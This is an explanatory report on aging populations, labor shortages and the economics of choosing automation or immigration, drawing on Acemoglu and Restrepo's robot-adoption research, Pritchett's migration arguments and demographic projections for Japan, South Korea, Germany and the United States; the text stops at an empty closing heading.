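# Automation, Aging Populations and Immigration Policy in the Age of AI

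## Aging, labor shortages and the choice between machines and migrants

Population aging is the rise in average age that occurs when birth rates fall and people live longer. In the countries that have aged most, the workforce is now shrinking, and governments can replace missing workers with machines, admit workers from abroad, or do some of each. Japan, South Korea and Germany all face this choice, and all three were heavy users of industrial robots (reprogrammable machines that move in three or more axes and do physical production tasks) well before the current wave of AI. Japan in particular has a reputation for choosing robots over migrants, and the evidence can partly settle how far it deserves that reputation.

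### Why the workforce shrinks

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. Without immigration, a generation replaces itself at a rate of about 2.1. The US rate was 1.60 in 2024, according to *The Demographic Outlook* (2026), a population projection by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). Japan's was 1.33 in 2020. South Korea's was 0.78 in 2022, according to Korea Daily's *Korea’s population set to plummet back to 1970s levels*. At that rate, 100 people in one generation would be replaced by about 37 in the next.

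A fall in births starts to shrink the workforce about twenty years later, and the effect is greatest when a large generation is retiring at the same time. Germany is at that point now, with its baby boomers about halfway through the move into retirement and much smaller cohorts behind them, according to the federal statistical office's release *By 2035, one quarter of Germany's population* (2025). Japan reached that point earlier. Its population aged 15 to 64 peaked in 1995 at 87.26 million.

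The same delay makes workforce projections firmer than most economic forecasts. Apart from future immigrants, everyone who will be 25 or older in 2050 is already alive, as *Some Snapshots of the US Demographic Future* (2026), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, emphasizes. Statisticians start from a census count by age and sex. For each later year, they add one year to everyone's age, subtract expected deaths, add net migration (arrivals minus departures), and add the babies that women of each age are likely to have. 岩澤, 別府 and colleagues (2023) used this method for Japan's official projection in *日本の将来推計人口（令和5年推計）について*, with high, medium and low assumptions about births. All three give the same number of people aged 15 to 64 until 2035.

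The table gives the central projections for the three countries. The Korean ratio comes from OECD population projections reported in Jun (2026), *Korea's dependency ratio to rise from OECD's lowest to highest by 2048*. The old-age dependency ratio is the number of people aged 65 and over per 100 people of working age. The German figures are not exactly comparable with the others because Destatis counts working age as 20 to 66 and old age from 67.

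| Country | Working-age population | Change | Old-age dependency ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 75.1 million (2020) to 45.4 million (2070) | −40% | 48 to 74 | 岩澤 and colleagues |
| South Korea | 36.7 million (2022) to 16.6 million (2072) | −55% | 31 (2026) to 103 (2070) | Korea Daily; Jun |
| Germany | 51.2 million (2024) to 41.2 million (2070) | −20% | 33 to between 43 and 61 | Destatis |

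South Korea's case is the most extreme, and its central projection is somewhat optimistic because it assumes fertility will recover to 1.0 children per woman. The working-age population is already declining. The 2025 census found 35.87 million people aged 15 to 64, below 70% of the population for the first time, according to Financial News' *South Korea Enters the Era of an 'Aging Nation'* (2026). By 2045 the country's old-age ratio should pass Japan's.

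The United States is aging too, but slowly. CBO counts 2.7 people aged 25 to 64 for each person aged 65 or older in 2026 and expects 2.2 in 2056, which raises the old-age ratio from about 37 to about 45 older people per 100 aged 25 to 64. The group aged 25 to 54 keeps growing until 2042. Immigration accounts for much of the difference from faster-aging countries. CBO expects deaths to exceed births from 2030 on, so without immigration the population would start to shrink that year. CBO puts net immigration at 410,000 in 2025 but assumes an average of 1.2 million a year from 2037, so its projections depend heavily on immigration policy, which can change.

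These numbers already include immigration, so they don't measure the gap that immigration might fill. Japan's projection assumes that about 164,000 more foreigners will arrive than leave each year until 2040, up from about 69,000 in the previous edition, and foreign residents reach 10.8% of the population in 2070. For Germany, Destatis projects 45.3 million people of working age in 2070 with high net immigration and 37.1 million with low, and even the higher number is well below today's. In South Korea, Statistics Korea expected the number of working-age nationals to fall by 9.5 million between 2022 and 2042 while working-age foreigners increase by 0.9 million, according to Daum News' *Korea’s working-age population to fall by 10 million in 2042*.

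Migration is also the part of a population projection most likely to be wrong. Japan's foreign population grew by 331,000, or 9.3%, in the year to November 2025, according to the Statistics Bureau of Japan's *人口推計* (2026). That is about double the yearly inflow in the official projection, though the two measures differ slightly. This growth helps explain why the population aged 15 to 64 fell by only 0.27% that year. Meanwhile, the Japanese government is making it harder for foreigners to live there, according to Ma's *Japan’s population is shrinking at an accelerating rate* (2026).

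### What a labor shortage is

Employers and ministries usually describe the result as a labor shortage. Economists use the term more narrowly, to mean that employers cannot fill jobs at the wages they offer, and some economists distrust the term altogether. In the textbook model of a market, an employer who cannot find workers raises the wage. More people apply, some rival employers decide that the work is no longer worth paying for, and the gap closes. A job that stays vacant for years therefore needs explaining, and one possibility is that the employer is unwilling to raise the wage.

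Gioino (2026), in *‘No one’s raising their hand’*, quotes Ally Warson, a partner at a venture capital firm, as saying of some 600,000 unfilled industrial jobs that "no one wants to do these jobs". Low pay might also explain the vacancies, and there is reason for some caution about the claim because Warson's firm has invested in a maker of construction robots.

A labor shortage can still last for good reasons. Suppose a care home needs ten carers and can find seven at $15 an hour. At $18 it would find all ten, but it can hardly pay the newcomers more than its existing staff, so its wage bill would rise from $105 an hour to $180, or $25 an hour for each extra carer. The manager may rationally leave the posts open and keep advertising them at $15. Public fees can have a similar effect, because a home cannot pass higher wages on to its customers if an insurer or a ministry sets the price of an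 hour of care.

The argument that better pay can end labor shortages is good for single occupations but weaker for whole countries. Higher wages in care will attract people from shops and restaurants, and some who were not working at all, but they cannot make up for past low birth rates. South Korea's labor ministry expects the number of people in work to rise by 367,000 between 2024 and 2029 and then to fall by 303,000 by 2034, according to Asia Business Daily's *Jobs to Drop Sharply From 2030* (2026). Over the whole decade it expects health and social welfare to gain 692,000 jobs and retail to lose 290,000. Germany will also need more care workers. Half of its people aged 80 and over needed long-term care in 2023, and Destatis expects that age group to grow from 6.1 million in 2024 to between 8.5 and 9.8 million in 2050. When the total number of workers stops growing, some employers cannot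 fill their jobs, and wages largely decide which ones. Families or taxpayers then have to pay enough for care to outbid other employers.

Wages also affect whether a machine is worth buying. *Population Aging Is Here. Immigration Can Offer Half an Answer*, a brief from the Migration Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, includes the argument that a large supply of cheap migrant labor can weaken employers' incentives to raise pay, invest in technology or redesign jobs. If that is right, a government that relieves a labor shortage with migrants also delays automation. The argument is plausible, but establishing cause and effect requires evidence.

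### The responses open to a country

A higher birth rate would add no workers for about two decades. Six other responses to labor shortages can work sooner, including immigration and automation, the use of machines or software for tasks people used to do.

Immigration works quickly, but it has severe limits as a way to hold the old-age ratio steady, because migrants also grow old and the number of new arrivals needed keeps rising. The Migration Policy Institute cites an OECD simulation in which the member countries' combined population would have to grow by 75% by 2050, far more than any government is contemplating. Canada admitted about 1.28 million newcomers in 2023, and over two years the share of Canadians who thought there was too much immigration rose from 27% to 58%. They most often gave housing as the reason.

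Countries can also draw more workers from their existing populations by raising the retirement age and employing more women and older people. South Korea's labor ministry estimates that 1.22 million more people would be working in 2034 if women, young people and older people took part in the labor market at Japan's 2024 rates. Most of that gain would presumably come from women and young people, because older Koreans already work more than older Japanese do. In 2025, 39.5% of Koreans aged 65 and over had jobs, according to The Korea Times' *1 in 5 South Koreans aged 65 and older in 2026* (2026). The figure for Japan is 26% in News On Japan's *Japan's Elderly Population Hits Record 29.6%*. Among Koreans aged 65 to 79, 58.7% want to work in future, and half of those give money as a reason, which suggests that some have pensions that are too small.

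Offshoring moves the work to another country instead of moving the workers. It suits factories and call centers, but it can't provide in-person care, such as helping a frail person bathe.

The last response is to accept less output. The Korea Times' *Can AI save aging East Asian economies?* reports a 2025 Bank of Korea estimate that a shrinking workforce could cut South Korea's gross domestic product by 16.5% between 2023 and 2050. Output per person would fall by less, since fewer people would share the total, but pensions and medical care for the old would still take a growing share of output.

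In practice, governments combine automation and immigration. Jun reports that in October 2026 South Korea's budget minister, Park Hong-geun, called for both the use of AI against population shortfalls and an immigration policy that reflects "practical realities". The Migration Policy Institute places China, which is betting on AI and other technology, near one end of the range and Spain, which is deliberately expanding its migrant workforce, near the other.

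### Two questions, and the machines they concern

It is unclear from such mixtures whether countries automate instead of admitting migrants. Economists ask whether machines and migrants are substitutes, so that more of one lowers demand for the other, or complements, so that more of one raises it. A newer question is how AI affects the countries migrants come from. AI now does some of the work of programmers, accountants and translators, and if it displaces them in their home countries, it may change who wants to move and where.

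The answers depend a good deal on the type of machine. Factory robots weld, lift and assemble on lines where each part arrives in a known position. They are an old and common technology. South Korea has about 1,012 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, compared with a world average of 162. Where they compete with migrants, they compete mostly with those in manufacturing.

Service robots work outside the production line, often among people. They deliver meals, clean floors, watch for falls or help carers lift patients. Progress has been slower in homes and on building sites, where many of the unfilled jobs are, because these workplaces are untidy and each one is different.

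AI software can write, calculate, translate and program but can't do physical work by itself, so it affects office work first. In a survey by the bank UBS, quoted by Gioino, the head of a Luxembourg construction firm says that "AI can't build a wall". According to the Migration Policy Institute's brief, researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found a 16% fall in employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. A country could therefore have too many junior programmers and too few carers in the same year, and AI software might add to the surplus without easing the shortage. The division between office and physical work is becoming less sharp, though, as engineers use AI models to control robots. Japan's economy ministry hopes the country will hold 30% of the world market for this "physical AI" by 2040.

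### Telling cause from coincidence

Japan has an old population and many robots. That alone does not show that aging led Japan to adopt robots, because Japan also builds many cars, and car plants everywhere use robots. Researchers have three main ways to address this problem. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

A *natural experiment* is an event or rule that changes the supply of labor for reasons unrelated to local conditions. Suppose 200 farms apply for seasonal workers from abroad, and the government allocates 100 permits by lottery, one per farm. Two years later, 30 of the losing farms have bought harvesting machines, compared with 12 of the winning farms. Because the permits were assigned at random, the 18 extra purchases are a fair estimate of the effect of going without migrants. Governments seldom hold such lotteries, so researchers usually rely on less clean comparisons,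 such as those created by a sudden border closure or a change in a quota.

*Difference-in-differences* suits those messier cases. Suppose a border closes, and factories near it go from 10 robots per 1,000 workers to 16, while factories far away go from 6 to 9. The nearby factories had more robots to begin with, so comparing levels would mislead. Comparing changes gives (16 − 10) − (9 − 6) = 3 robots per 1,000 workers as the effect of the closure. This assumes that the nearby factories would also have added 3 if the border had stayed open. Researchers can check whether the two groups had similar trends before the closure. If they did, the assumption is more believable but still not proven.

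An *instrument* helps when the cause and the outcome may influence each other. An aging workforce may lead firms to buy robots, but firms that buy robots may also hire fewer young people, who then move away and leave an older population behind. The instrument in this case must be an outside factor that shifts age and affects robots only through age. Birth rates from forty years ago are a candidate, since today's robots could not have influenced how many children people had then. Suppose countries where births once fell steeply now have 10 more older workers per 100 younger ones than other countries, and 5 more robots per 1,000 workers. Dividing 5 by 10 gives an estimate of half a robot per 1,000 workers for each additional older worker per 100 younger ones. But past birth rates may be linked to robot use in other ways. If the countries where births fell early also improved their schools early,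 and better-educated workforces adopt robots more readily, the estimate includes some of the effect of schooling.

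## Economic theory: when machines replace migrants and when they do not

An employer who cannot fill a job at the going wage can pay more, hire from abroad or buy a machine. Economists usually analyze this choice with the task model, in which each task goes to labor or machines, whichever does it more cheaply. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) use the model in *Demographics and Automation* to explain why aging countries install robots. Their reasoning applies to migration with little change, since young migrants, like young natives, add to the supply of people who can do manual work.

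### When a firm buys the machine

Acemoglu and Restrepo picture each industry as a row of production tasks, such as welding, lifting and fitting parts. Existing technology covers the tasks up to some point in the row, and beyond that point only people can do the work. Where a machine does exist, the firm compares two costs. Let W be the hourly wage, P the hourly cost of the machine, and A the amount a worker gets done in an hour relative to the machine. Labor then costs W/A for each machine-hour of work, and the firm automates when

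W/A > P

Suppose a machine costs 22 an hour and works exactly as fast as a person, so that A = 1 (all the numbers are invented). At a wage of 20, the firm hires people. Then several workers retire, the firm cannot replace them at 20, and the wage climbs to 26. The machine now saves 4 an hour, or about 15%, so the firm buys it. If the government instead admits enough migrants to hold the wage at 21, the firm keeps hiring people. This only delays the purchase, because the firm will buy the machine even with the migrants there if its cost falls to 20.

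The worker's relative speed matters as much as the wage. If workers are 1.25 times as fast as the machine (A = 1.25), then at a wage of 26 the firm spends 20.80 on labor for the work a machine does in an hour, and it keeps its workers until the wage passes 27.50. A strawberry picker who is four times as fast as a picking robot would keep the job up to a wage of 88. The same labor shortage can therefore lead a car plant to install robots and leave a farm with unpicked fruit.

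*Automation and Low-Skill Labor* (Mann and Pozzoli, 2022) adds migrants to a model of this kind. Natives choose between high-skill and low-skill tasks according to the pay, while immigrants can do only low-skill tasks. More immigrants lower the low-skill wage, so robots are less often cheaper than workers. This matches the paper's finding that firms in Denmark imported fewer robots if more migrants had settled nearby. The model's prediction depends on the assumption that robots and low-skilled workers (in the paper's data, people who have not completed secondary education) are substitutes.

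For immigration to reduce automation, wages must also be able to fall. Mann and Pozzoli expect a weaker effect where collective agreements set minimum wages, as they do in Denmark. If an agreement fixed the wage at 24 in the example, the firm would buy the machine no matter how many migrants arrived.

Automation can then lower or raise wages. Workers who lose their tasks crowd into the remaining ones, which pushes pay down. But cheaper production raises output, and with it the demand for every kind of labor. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that the crowding effect is larger when machines are only slightly cheaper than workers, because the savings are then small. When a shortage of manual workers caused the automation, however, the machines reverse at most part of the wage increase from the shortage, so those workers still earn more than they did before it.

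### When scarcity leads to invention

The discussion so far has assumed that the machine is already for sale. Directed technical change is the idea that the scarcity or high cost of an input also steers inventors toward technology that uses less of it. The British economist John Hicks gave an early statement of this idea in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), writing that a change in the relative prices of labor and capital is "itself a spur to invention". He called the resulting inventions induced, and those that the general progress of science would have produced anyway autonomous.

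Acemoglu and Restrepo extend their model to include companies that each design and sell machines for one industry. A company earns more when its machines save the industry more money, and machines that replace expensive labor save more. Higher wages therefore make automation research more profitable, particularly in industries that employ many manual workers and whose tasks are technically easy to automate. They also report that aging countries patent and export more automation technology.

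Hicks pointed out that a higher wage can prompt inventions that would have been profitable even at the old one. Suppose a rise in the hourly wage from 20 to 26 prompts research that yields a machine costing 18 an hour. Admitting migrants afterwards and returning the wage to 20 would not bring the jobs back, because the machine would still be cheaper. Hicks thought such inventions uncommon, but he considered them the only serious threat to workers' real incomes. If he was right about how they arise, a few years of closed borders could change production permanently.

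Economic historians have relied heavily on the idea that scarce or expensive labor encourages mechanization. H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that American manufacturers of the 19th century mechanized faster than British ones because labor was scarcer in America. Robert Allen has explained the Industrial Revolution similarly, arguing that high wages made the spinning jenny profitable in Britain, while it spread much more slowly in France and India.

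*When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu 2010) recounts these cases and then shows that the general claim is false. Scarcity makes labor-saving machines more attractive, but it also leaves fewer workers to use any new technology and lower profits to pay for it. Which effect is larger depends on how the technology changes the value of an additional worker. Welding robots, for example, reduce how much one more welder adds to a factory's output. Acemoglu calls such technology strongly labor saving and proves that scarcity encourages it. A better hand drill increases how much one more worker adds. Scarcity discourages this kind of technology, which he calls strongly labor complementary, because a smaller workforce is a smaller market for drills.

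He adds that most standard models of economic growth assume that technology complements labor. Wages have also risen along with technology for two centuries, which he takes as a sign that this may be the more plausible view of technology in general, although he shows that wages can rise with labor-saving technology too. Restricting migration should thus slow down some inventions and speed up others, with robots among the most likely to speed up.

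### Which workers migrants replace, and which they help

Migrants lower the wage in W/A > P only if they compete with existing workers for the same jobs. Economists measure this competition with the elasticity of substitution between migrant and native labor, which is high when employers treat the two as nearly interchangeable. *The Elasticity of Substitution between Native and Immigrant Labor* (Kantova, Havranek and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,091 estimates from 41 studies. The simple average implies an elasticity of about 13. Less precise estimates tended to be lower, which suggests that researchers report some results more readily than others. Correcting for this raised the figure to about 22. The paper's preferred estimates, which also favor the most detailed data, are about 17 for regional studies and 8 for national ones.

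At an elasticity of 17, a 10% rise in migrant labor relative to native labor lowers migrants' pay relative to natives' by about 0.6%. At an elasticity of 8, the drop is about 1.25%. Pay for the two groups therefore moves almost together, and a firm considering a robot faces much the same wage whichever group it hires from. This supports the basic account, in which migration relieves a labor shortage and delays automation. But the elasticity describes competition between people with similar schooling and experience, not how easily a robot replaces either group or how far wages in general fall when migrants arrive.

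Farm work is the main exception. The studies of farm workers in the collection imply an elasticity of 1.9, so the same 10% rise would cut migrants' relative pay by about 5%. This figure is much less certain than the general one because it rests on 34 estimates, which Kantova and colleagues attribute to two papers. If it is roughly right, natives are poor substitutes for migrant farm workers, and a farm that loses its migrants has to mechanize, switch crops or stop farming. American growers turned to mechanical harvesters after the United States stopped admitting Mexican workers known as braceros.

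Immigration does not delay automation when no machine can do the job, even where migrants compete with natives. In Brookings' *People over Robots* (2023), a public debate on automation policy, the development economist Lant Pritchett gave the example of cleaning a hotel room, which is easy for a person and enormously complex for a machine. If no machine can do the job at any price, people will clean the rooms whether the wage is 26 or 40. The hotel can pay the higher wage, charge guests more or close a floor. Admitting cleaners from abroad therefore does not delay the purchase of a machine, though it may weaken the incentive to develop one.

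Migrants can also raise the demand for machines by doing the work around them. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, middle-aged people do production tasks, older people do support tasks such as office and service work, and the factory needs both. More support workers make each production worker more valuable, which raises the production wage and the incentive to automate. Aging increases robot use in this way. Similarly, a migrant who takes a support job, say in the canteen or the warehouse office, encourages automation on the production line, while a migrant who joins the line discourages it. The number of migrants alone is therefore a poor guide to how migration will affect robot use.

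Other migrants design, program or install the machines. More robotics engineers make it cheaper to develop and set up a robot, so P falls. If a supply of foreign technicians lowered the cost of the machine in the example from 22 to 19 an hour, the firm would automate at the original wage of 20, even without a labor shortage. According to research that Kantova and colleagues cite, skilled immigrants in the United States tend to concentrate on quantitative and analytical work, while natives move toward jobs that depend on communication. A country that admits engineers and restricts laborers speeds up automation by making machines cheaper and labor scarcer, while the opposite policy slows it down.

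### AI and the jobs that employers cannot fill

This reasoning relies on the machine doing the same job that is short of workers. Industrial robots fit this assumption quite well, since they took over manual factory work as the supply of manual workers shrank, but AI software fits it poorly.

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, tried to rank occupations by how open they are to automation in principle, whatever current products can do. The ranking covers about 19,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations. Three AI models scored each task on four traits:

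- whether people differ widely in how well they do it;
- how much digital data about it exists;
- how much of it depends on know-how that people find hard to put into words;
- whether the human brain has a built-in advantage at it.

Moravec's paradox is the observation that some tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and vice versa. One explanation is that our ancestors evolved balance, grip and sight over millions of years, so nearly everyone is good at them and machines have a lot to catch up on. Mathematics is recent, and people's ability at it varies enormously.

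Management, science and technical occupations were the most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction were the least. Online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers had some of the highest scores, while riggers, power-line repairers and oil-field laborers had some of the lowest. Better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed.

Schaal's exact scores may be unreliable. Schaal did not have people check them, and the models' instructions used examples such as software debugging, which may have raised the scores of similar jobs. One of the three models also gave high scores to almost any job with "technician" in the title. The broad pattern is more reliable, as the scores agree fairly closely (a correlation of 0.72) with an earlier index of how much time GPT-4 could save on each task. They are negatively correlated with an index built from robot patents, so the jobs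 most exposed to AI tend to be less exposed to robots.

The same reasoning applies to much care work, although care is not among Schaal's three lowest groups. Software can write a carer's notes and plan shifts, but it can't wash or lift people. In the task model, software that takes over the notes raises A. If it lets a carer look after 10% more residents, the wage at which a care robot becomes worthwhile rises from 22 to 24.20. AI can therefore make carers more productive and postpone their possible replacement by robots. A country short of carers still gains, since the same staff can look after more people.

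AI might also ease the shortage indirectly by pushing office workers into other jobs. Those who took up care or building work would affect wages there and delay the adoption of robots, just as migrants do. Few are likely to move willingly, because the occupations exposed to AI pay better on average and a graphic designer cannot become a roofer without training. If total vacancies fell because AI had reduced office vacancies, that would therefore be a bad reason for a government to admit fewer builders.

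### Pritchett's argument against automating around the border

The theory so far treats each country's supply of workers as given, and firms and inventors respond to it. Pritchett (2019), in *The Future of Jobs Is Facing One, Maybe Two, of the Biggest*, points out that governments create much of the scarcity themselves by keeping out people who would gladly do the work. He asks why the best engineers and entrepreneurs, the world's rarest resource, are busy economizing on people without much schooling, one of its most plentiful. He compares the problem to climate change. Inventors put too little effort into replacing coal when burning it costs less than the damage it does, and too much into replacing truck drivers when border rules make a driver cost far more than the wage at which somebody would willingly come and drive.

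His evidence that the distortion is large comes from comparing the pay of similar workers in different places. With two colleagues, he matched immigrants in the United States who had not finished high school with people of the same age, sex, schooling and birthplace who had stayed at home. They adjusted for the cost of living and for the possibility that migrants are more able than those who stay. An Indian worker earned about $23,800 a year in the United States and at most $4,000 in India, a gap of 493%. For Nigerians the figures were $18,700 and $1,200. By comparison, the US sugar quota of the 1980s, which trade economists like to cite as an extreme case, raised the price of sugar by 160%.

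Pritchett's complaint fits the adoption condition. Across 40 countries, workers of this kind earned an average of $10.51 an hour in the United States and $2.28 at home. A hypothetical checkout machine that cost $8 an hour would be cheaper than a worker paid the American wage, but more expensive than a migrant willing to come for $5, which is more than twice the wage at home.

Pritchett thinks much invention falls into that gap, and he summed up his view in the Brookings debate as "False necessity is the mother of dumb invention."

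Automation can also harm workers abroad, because machines cross borders more easily than workers do. Pritchett has said that the French supermarket chain Carrefour was bringing self-checkout to Kenya, a country with no shortage of cashiers. In *Why are geniuses destroying jobs in Uganda?*, he recalls seeing a poster in Boston recruiting engineers to build robots for Amazon on the same day that a development worker told him Uganda's hardest problem was finding jobs for its young people. Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory gives this worry some support. In their model, automation raises or protects manual wages in the aging countries that develop it, but it can lower wages and employment in countries that only adopt it.

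Labor scarcity can raise output per worker without making a country better off. Defenders of restriction can argue that scarcity makes countries productive, and that cheap migrant labor would have kept Habakkuk's Americans at their hand tools. They are partly right. In the example, a shortage moved the firm from workers at 20 to a machine at 22, which raised output per worker, but the same work now uses more resources. Acemoglu proves more generally that a small shift caused by scarcity cannot leave the country better off when competitive firms choose among known technologies and nobody else benefits from their choices. If it could, firms would already have made the change.

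Labor scarcity can lead to real technological progress when firms learn from one another's machines, or when a supplier with market power had been holding technology back. Even then, Acemoglu notes, total output may fall because fewer people are working, unless technology improves enough to outweigh the loss.

Average productivity is also a misleading way to judge migration. If 90 workers each produce 30 an hour, and 10 migrants join them who each produce 12, up from 3 at home, the average falls from 30 to 28.2. But total output rises from 2,700 to 2,820, and nobody produces less than before. Pritchett's case is strongest here, because moving a person to a richer country multiplies what that person produces, and few machines can raise a worker's output as much.

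Pritchett's estimates describe the wage gap only at today's level of migration. The ten countries with the widest gaps have 828 million people aged 15 to 49, and if a large share of them came, wages for such work in rich countries would fall and later arrivals would gain much less than the first. He also offers little direct evidence that engineers who stopped building checkout machines would turn to something more useful. His argument fits self-driving trucks and care robots better than AI that writes reports. He accepts that the growth of computing power more or less happened by itself, so that kind of AI looks closer to Hicks's autonomous invention.

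Pritchett proposes separating the right to work in a country from the right to become a citizen. He wants many more temporary guest-worker schemes and a regulated industry to recruit, train, place and protect the workers and ensure that they return home. Simon Johnson, the MIT economist who debated him, was sympathetic but worried about people already in low-paid jobs. He said four decades of automation had pushed many middle-income workers into such jobs, and asked how employers would raise pay in care work while bringing in more migrants. Pritchett answered that there will soon be too few native-born workers to fill these jobs, and that most native-born workers do not want them.

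The theory suggests that Johnson's concern is justified. Migrants and natives with similar schooling are close substitutes, so the existing manual workers in the example earn 21 with migration and could earn more without it, even after some machines arrive. The migrants gain far more than these workers lose, but the migrants cannot vote.

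## Comparing countries: do aging societies automate more?

If firms buy machines when manual workers become scarce, countries that age faster should install more robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo tested this prediction in the paper that sets out their theory and found that it holds for factories. Their evidence is only indirectly relevant to migration, because they compare countries by how fast they age, not by immigration policy.

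### Aging and robots in 60 countries

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, surveys robot suppliers and publishes the number of industrial robots in each country. Acemoglu and Restrepo used its figures for 60 countries from 1993 to 2014. They divided each country's robots by its 1990 industrial workforce, so that a later fall in factory jobs could not by itself raise the ratio. That workforce includes workers in mining, construction and utilities as well as manufacturing.

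They measured aging as the rise between 1990 and 2025 in the number of people aged 56 and over per 100 people aged 21 to 55. The 2025 figure was a United Nations forecast. A robot lasts about 12 years, so a firm that bought one in 2013 had to consider who would be available to work until 2025.

The average country had 0.63 robots per 1,000 industrial workers in 1993 and 3.47 in 2014. In the faster-aging half of the countries the number rose from 0.87 to 5.05, and in the slower-aging half from 0.40 to 1.90. To separate aging from other differences, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated an equation of this form:

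yearly rise in robots per 1,000 workers = β × aging + other factors

The other factors are a country's region and its initial income, population, schooling and age structure. The estimate of β was 0.73. If the ratio rises by 20 points, the equation gives 0.2 × 0.73, or about 0.15 extra robots per 1,000 workers each year, which adds up to about three over the whole period. Twenty points is roughly the difference between Germany, where the ratio rises by 51 points, and the United States, where it rises by 28. With Germany's demography, the United States would therefore have added about three more robots per 1,000 workers, closing about half the gap in robot adoption between the two countries. In the paper's summary, a 10-point rise in the ratio goes with 1.6 more robots per 1,000 workers, compared with an average increase of about 3.

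These estimates come from 60 data points and have a wide margin of error. Values of β from about 0.3 to 1.2 are consistent with the data, so aging could account for between a fifth and four fifths of the gap between Germany and the United States. MIT News' *Study*, a summary for general readers, puts the share at 80%, which matches a version of the estimate that gives more weight to countries with more manufacturing. This weighting is reasonable, since most industrial robots are in factories, but it makes the result depend on a few large economies.

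Acemoglu and Restrepo also report that aging alone explains about 35% of the variation in robot adoption across countries. This means that predicting each country's adoption from its aging produces squared errors about 35% smaller than guessing the average for every country. That is a large share for a single variable, but it measures how closely aging and adoption move together, and it would be the same if robot adoption caused aging.

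### What past birth rates can fix

Robots can drive young workers out of a region, which makes aging look like the cause of the robots. A simple comparison can also understate the effect of aging. If a region's factories boom, they may install robots and hire more people at the same time. Young workers then move there, leaving the region with many robots and a younger population.

To avoid both errors, Acemoglu and Restrepo used each country's birth rates between 1950 and 1984 as an instrument to predict how much it would age. A country with many births in the 1950s and few in the 1970s, for example, should age quickly after 1990. They then compared robot adoption with only this predicted aging, which excluded any aging caused by people moving in response to wages and jobs.

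Using past birth rates as an instrument for aging changed the cross-country estimate little, raising β from 0.73 to 0.78. The instrument mattered much more within the United States, where people move more easily than they do between countries. Acemoglu and Restrepo had no count of robots for 722 local labor markets, so they recorded whether each one had an integrator, a firm that installs and maintains robots. Without the instrument, a 10-percentage-point increase in aging went with a 1.5-point higher chance of having an integrator. With it, the increase was 6.45 points, compared with an average chance of 20%. The gap suggests that internal migration can hide much of the effect of aging.

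Past birth rates might affect robot adoption through schooling as well as aging. Controlling for changes in schooling and women's employment lowered the estimated effect of aging, but a clear effect remained. Aging between 1950 and 1990 did not predict robot adoption after 1993, as one would expect if firms respond to their present and future workforce. Acemoglu and Restrepo also found the link, though less precisely, when they tested only whether each country adopted robots faster in the period when it aged faster. This comparison removes the influence of permanent national traits, such as a tradition of engineering. The result does not depend only on South Korea, which aged and adopted robots fastest, although some estimates shrink when it is given less weight.

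### Why the effect appears in factories and not in computers

Aging leads countries to buy more of some technologies but not others. Acemoglu and Restrepo studied the imports of 129 countries and found that aging countries bought relatively more robots, automatic welding machines, numerically controlled machine tools (which follow a program) and knitting machines. They found no such pattern for computers, manual machine tools, vending machines or laundry machines. The results for vending and laundry machines count against another explanation, that older customers want more automated goods and services.

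The age at which people do manual work explains the difference. In the United States, the ratio of blue-collar workers to office and service workers drops sharply from about age 50 or 55. When robots arrive in an area, it is mainly people aged 35 to 54 who lose jobs and pay. Those just above that age are mildly affected, and those over 65 are not affected. Aging therefore makes the workers whose jobs robots can do scarcer. It does not make clerks scarce in the same way, since older people can stay in office work. Computers also often help workers do their existing tasks instead of replacing them.

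If this explanation is right, aging should matter most in industries that rely on younger manual workers, and it does. A 10-point rise in the ratio adds about 0.25 robots per 1,000 workers a year in chemicals, plastics and pharmaceuticals, but only 0.05 in textiles, which has an older workforce. Aging also had no effect on imports of tractors and other farm machinery, so the result for factories is a poor basis for predicting what farms will do.

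A difference in aging as large as the one between Germany and the United States also roughly doubles robot exports relative to exports of comparable goods and raises robot patents relative to other patents by 24%.

The effects on output and pay are mixed. In 24 countries between 1995 and 2007, aging had no clear effect on output per worker in the average industry. But where aging was 10 points greater, output per worker grew 16% more in industries where robots could do many tasks than in those where they could do few. Workers' share of income also fell in aging countries. Acemoglu told MIT News that using robots to fill gaps left by missing workers may explain why workers have fared better in Germany, Japan and South Korea than in the United States. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it directly, and those countries differ from the United States in many other ways.

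### Age structure or population growth

Ana Abeliansky and Klaus Prettner studied the same question independently in a 2017 working paper, *Automation and Demographic Change*. They focused on slowing population growth, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo focused on the balance between age groups. The two usually go together, because a fall in births slows growth and raises the average age, but one can change without the other. For example, two countries could both have populations that stay at 10 million. If every age group stays the same size in the first, while half a million people in the second move from the younger group to the older one without being replaced, only the second loses manual workers.

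Acemoglu and Restrepo found that population change no longer mattered for robot use once they accounted for age structure. A larger older group went with more robots, and a larger group aged 21 to 55 went with fewer, by a similar amount. The share of people over 65 did not matter separately either. Their reading seems better supported, although they tested the rival explanation with their own data and measures. On their reading, admitting migrants to keep the total population steady should affect robot use only if it also changes the balance between older and younger workers.

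### From aging to immigration

If the estimates apply to immigration, a rough calculation suggests that admitting young migrants would reduce robot installation, but that a country would need a great deal of immigration to offset fast aging. Suppose a country has 50 people aged 56 and over per 100 aged 21 to 55, and it admits five migrants aged 21 to 55 for every 100 residents of that age. The ratio falls from 50 to 47.6, or by 2.4 points. At 1.6 robots for every 10 points, that means about 0.4 fewer robots per 1,000 workers over two decades, roughly an eighth of the average increase.

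The calculation assumes that migrants take the same kinds of jobs as natives of their age, which the cross-country evidence cannot confirm. Depending on which jobs migrants take, their effect on automation could be larger than calculated, absent or reversed. The instrument also excludes the part of aging that comes from migration, so it is useful for isolating the effect of births but not for measuring the effect of a visa rule.

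The sample is also a problem. Acemoglu and Restrepo left out Kuwait, Oman, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Iran, partly because immigration heavily shapes those countries' age structure and partly because they have few robots. They included Japan in the export data but left it out of the estimates of robot adoption, because the IFR changed what it counted as a robot there in 2000. The figures of 35% and 1.6 robots therefore exclude Japan, the best-known example of a country that supposedly chose robots over migrants.

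### Robot density today

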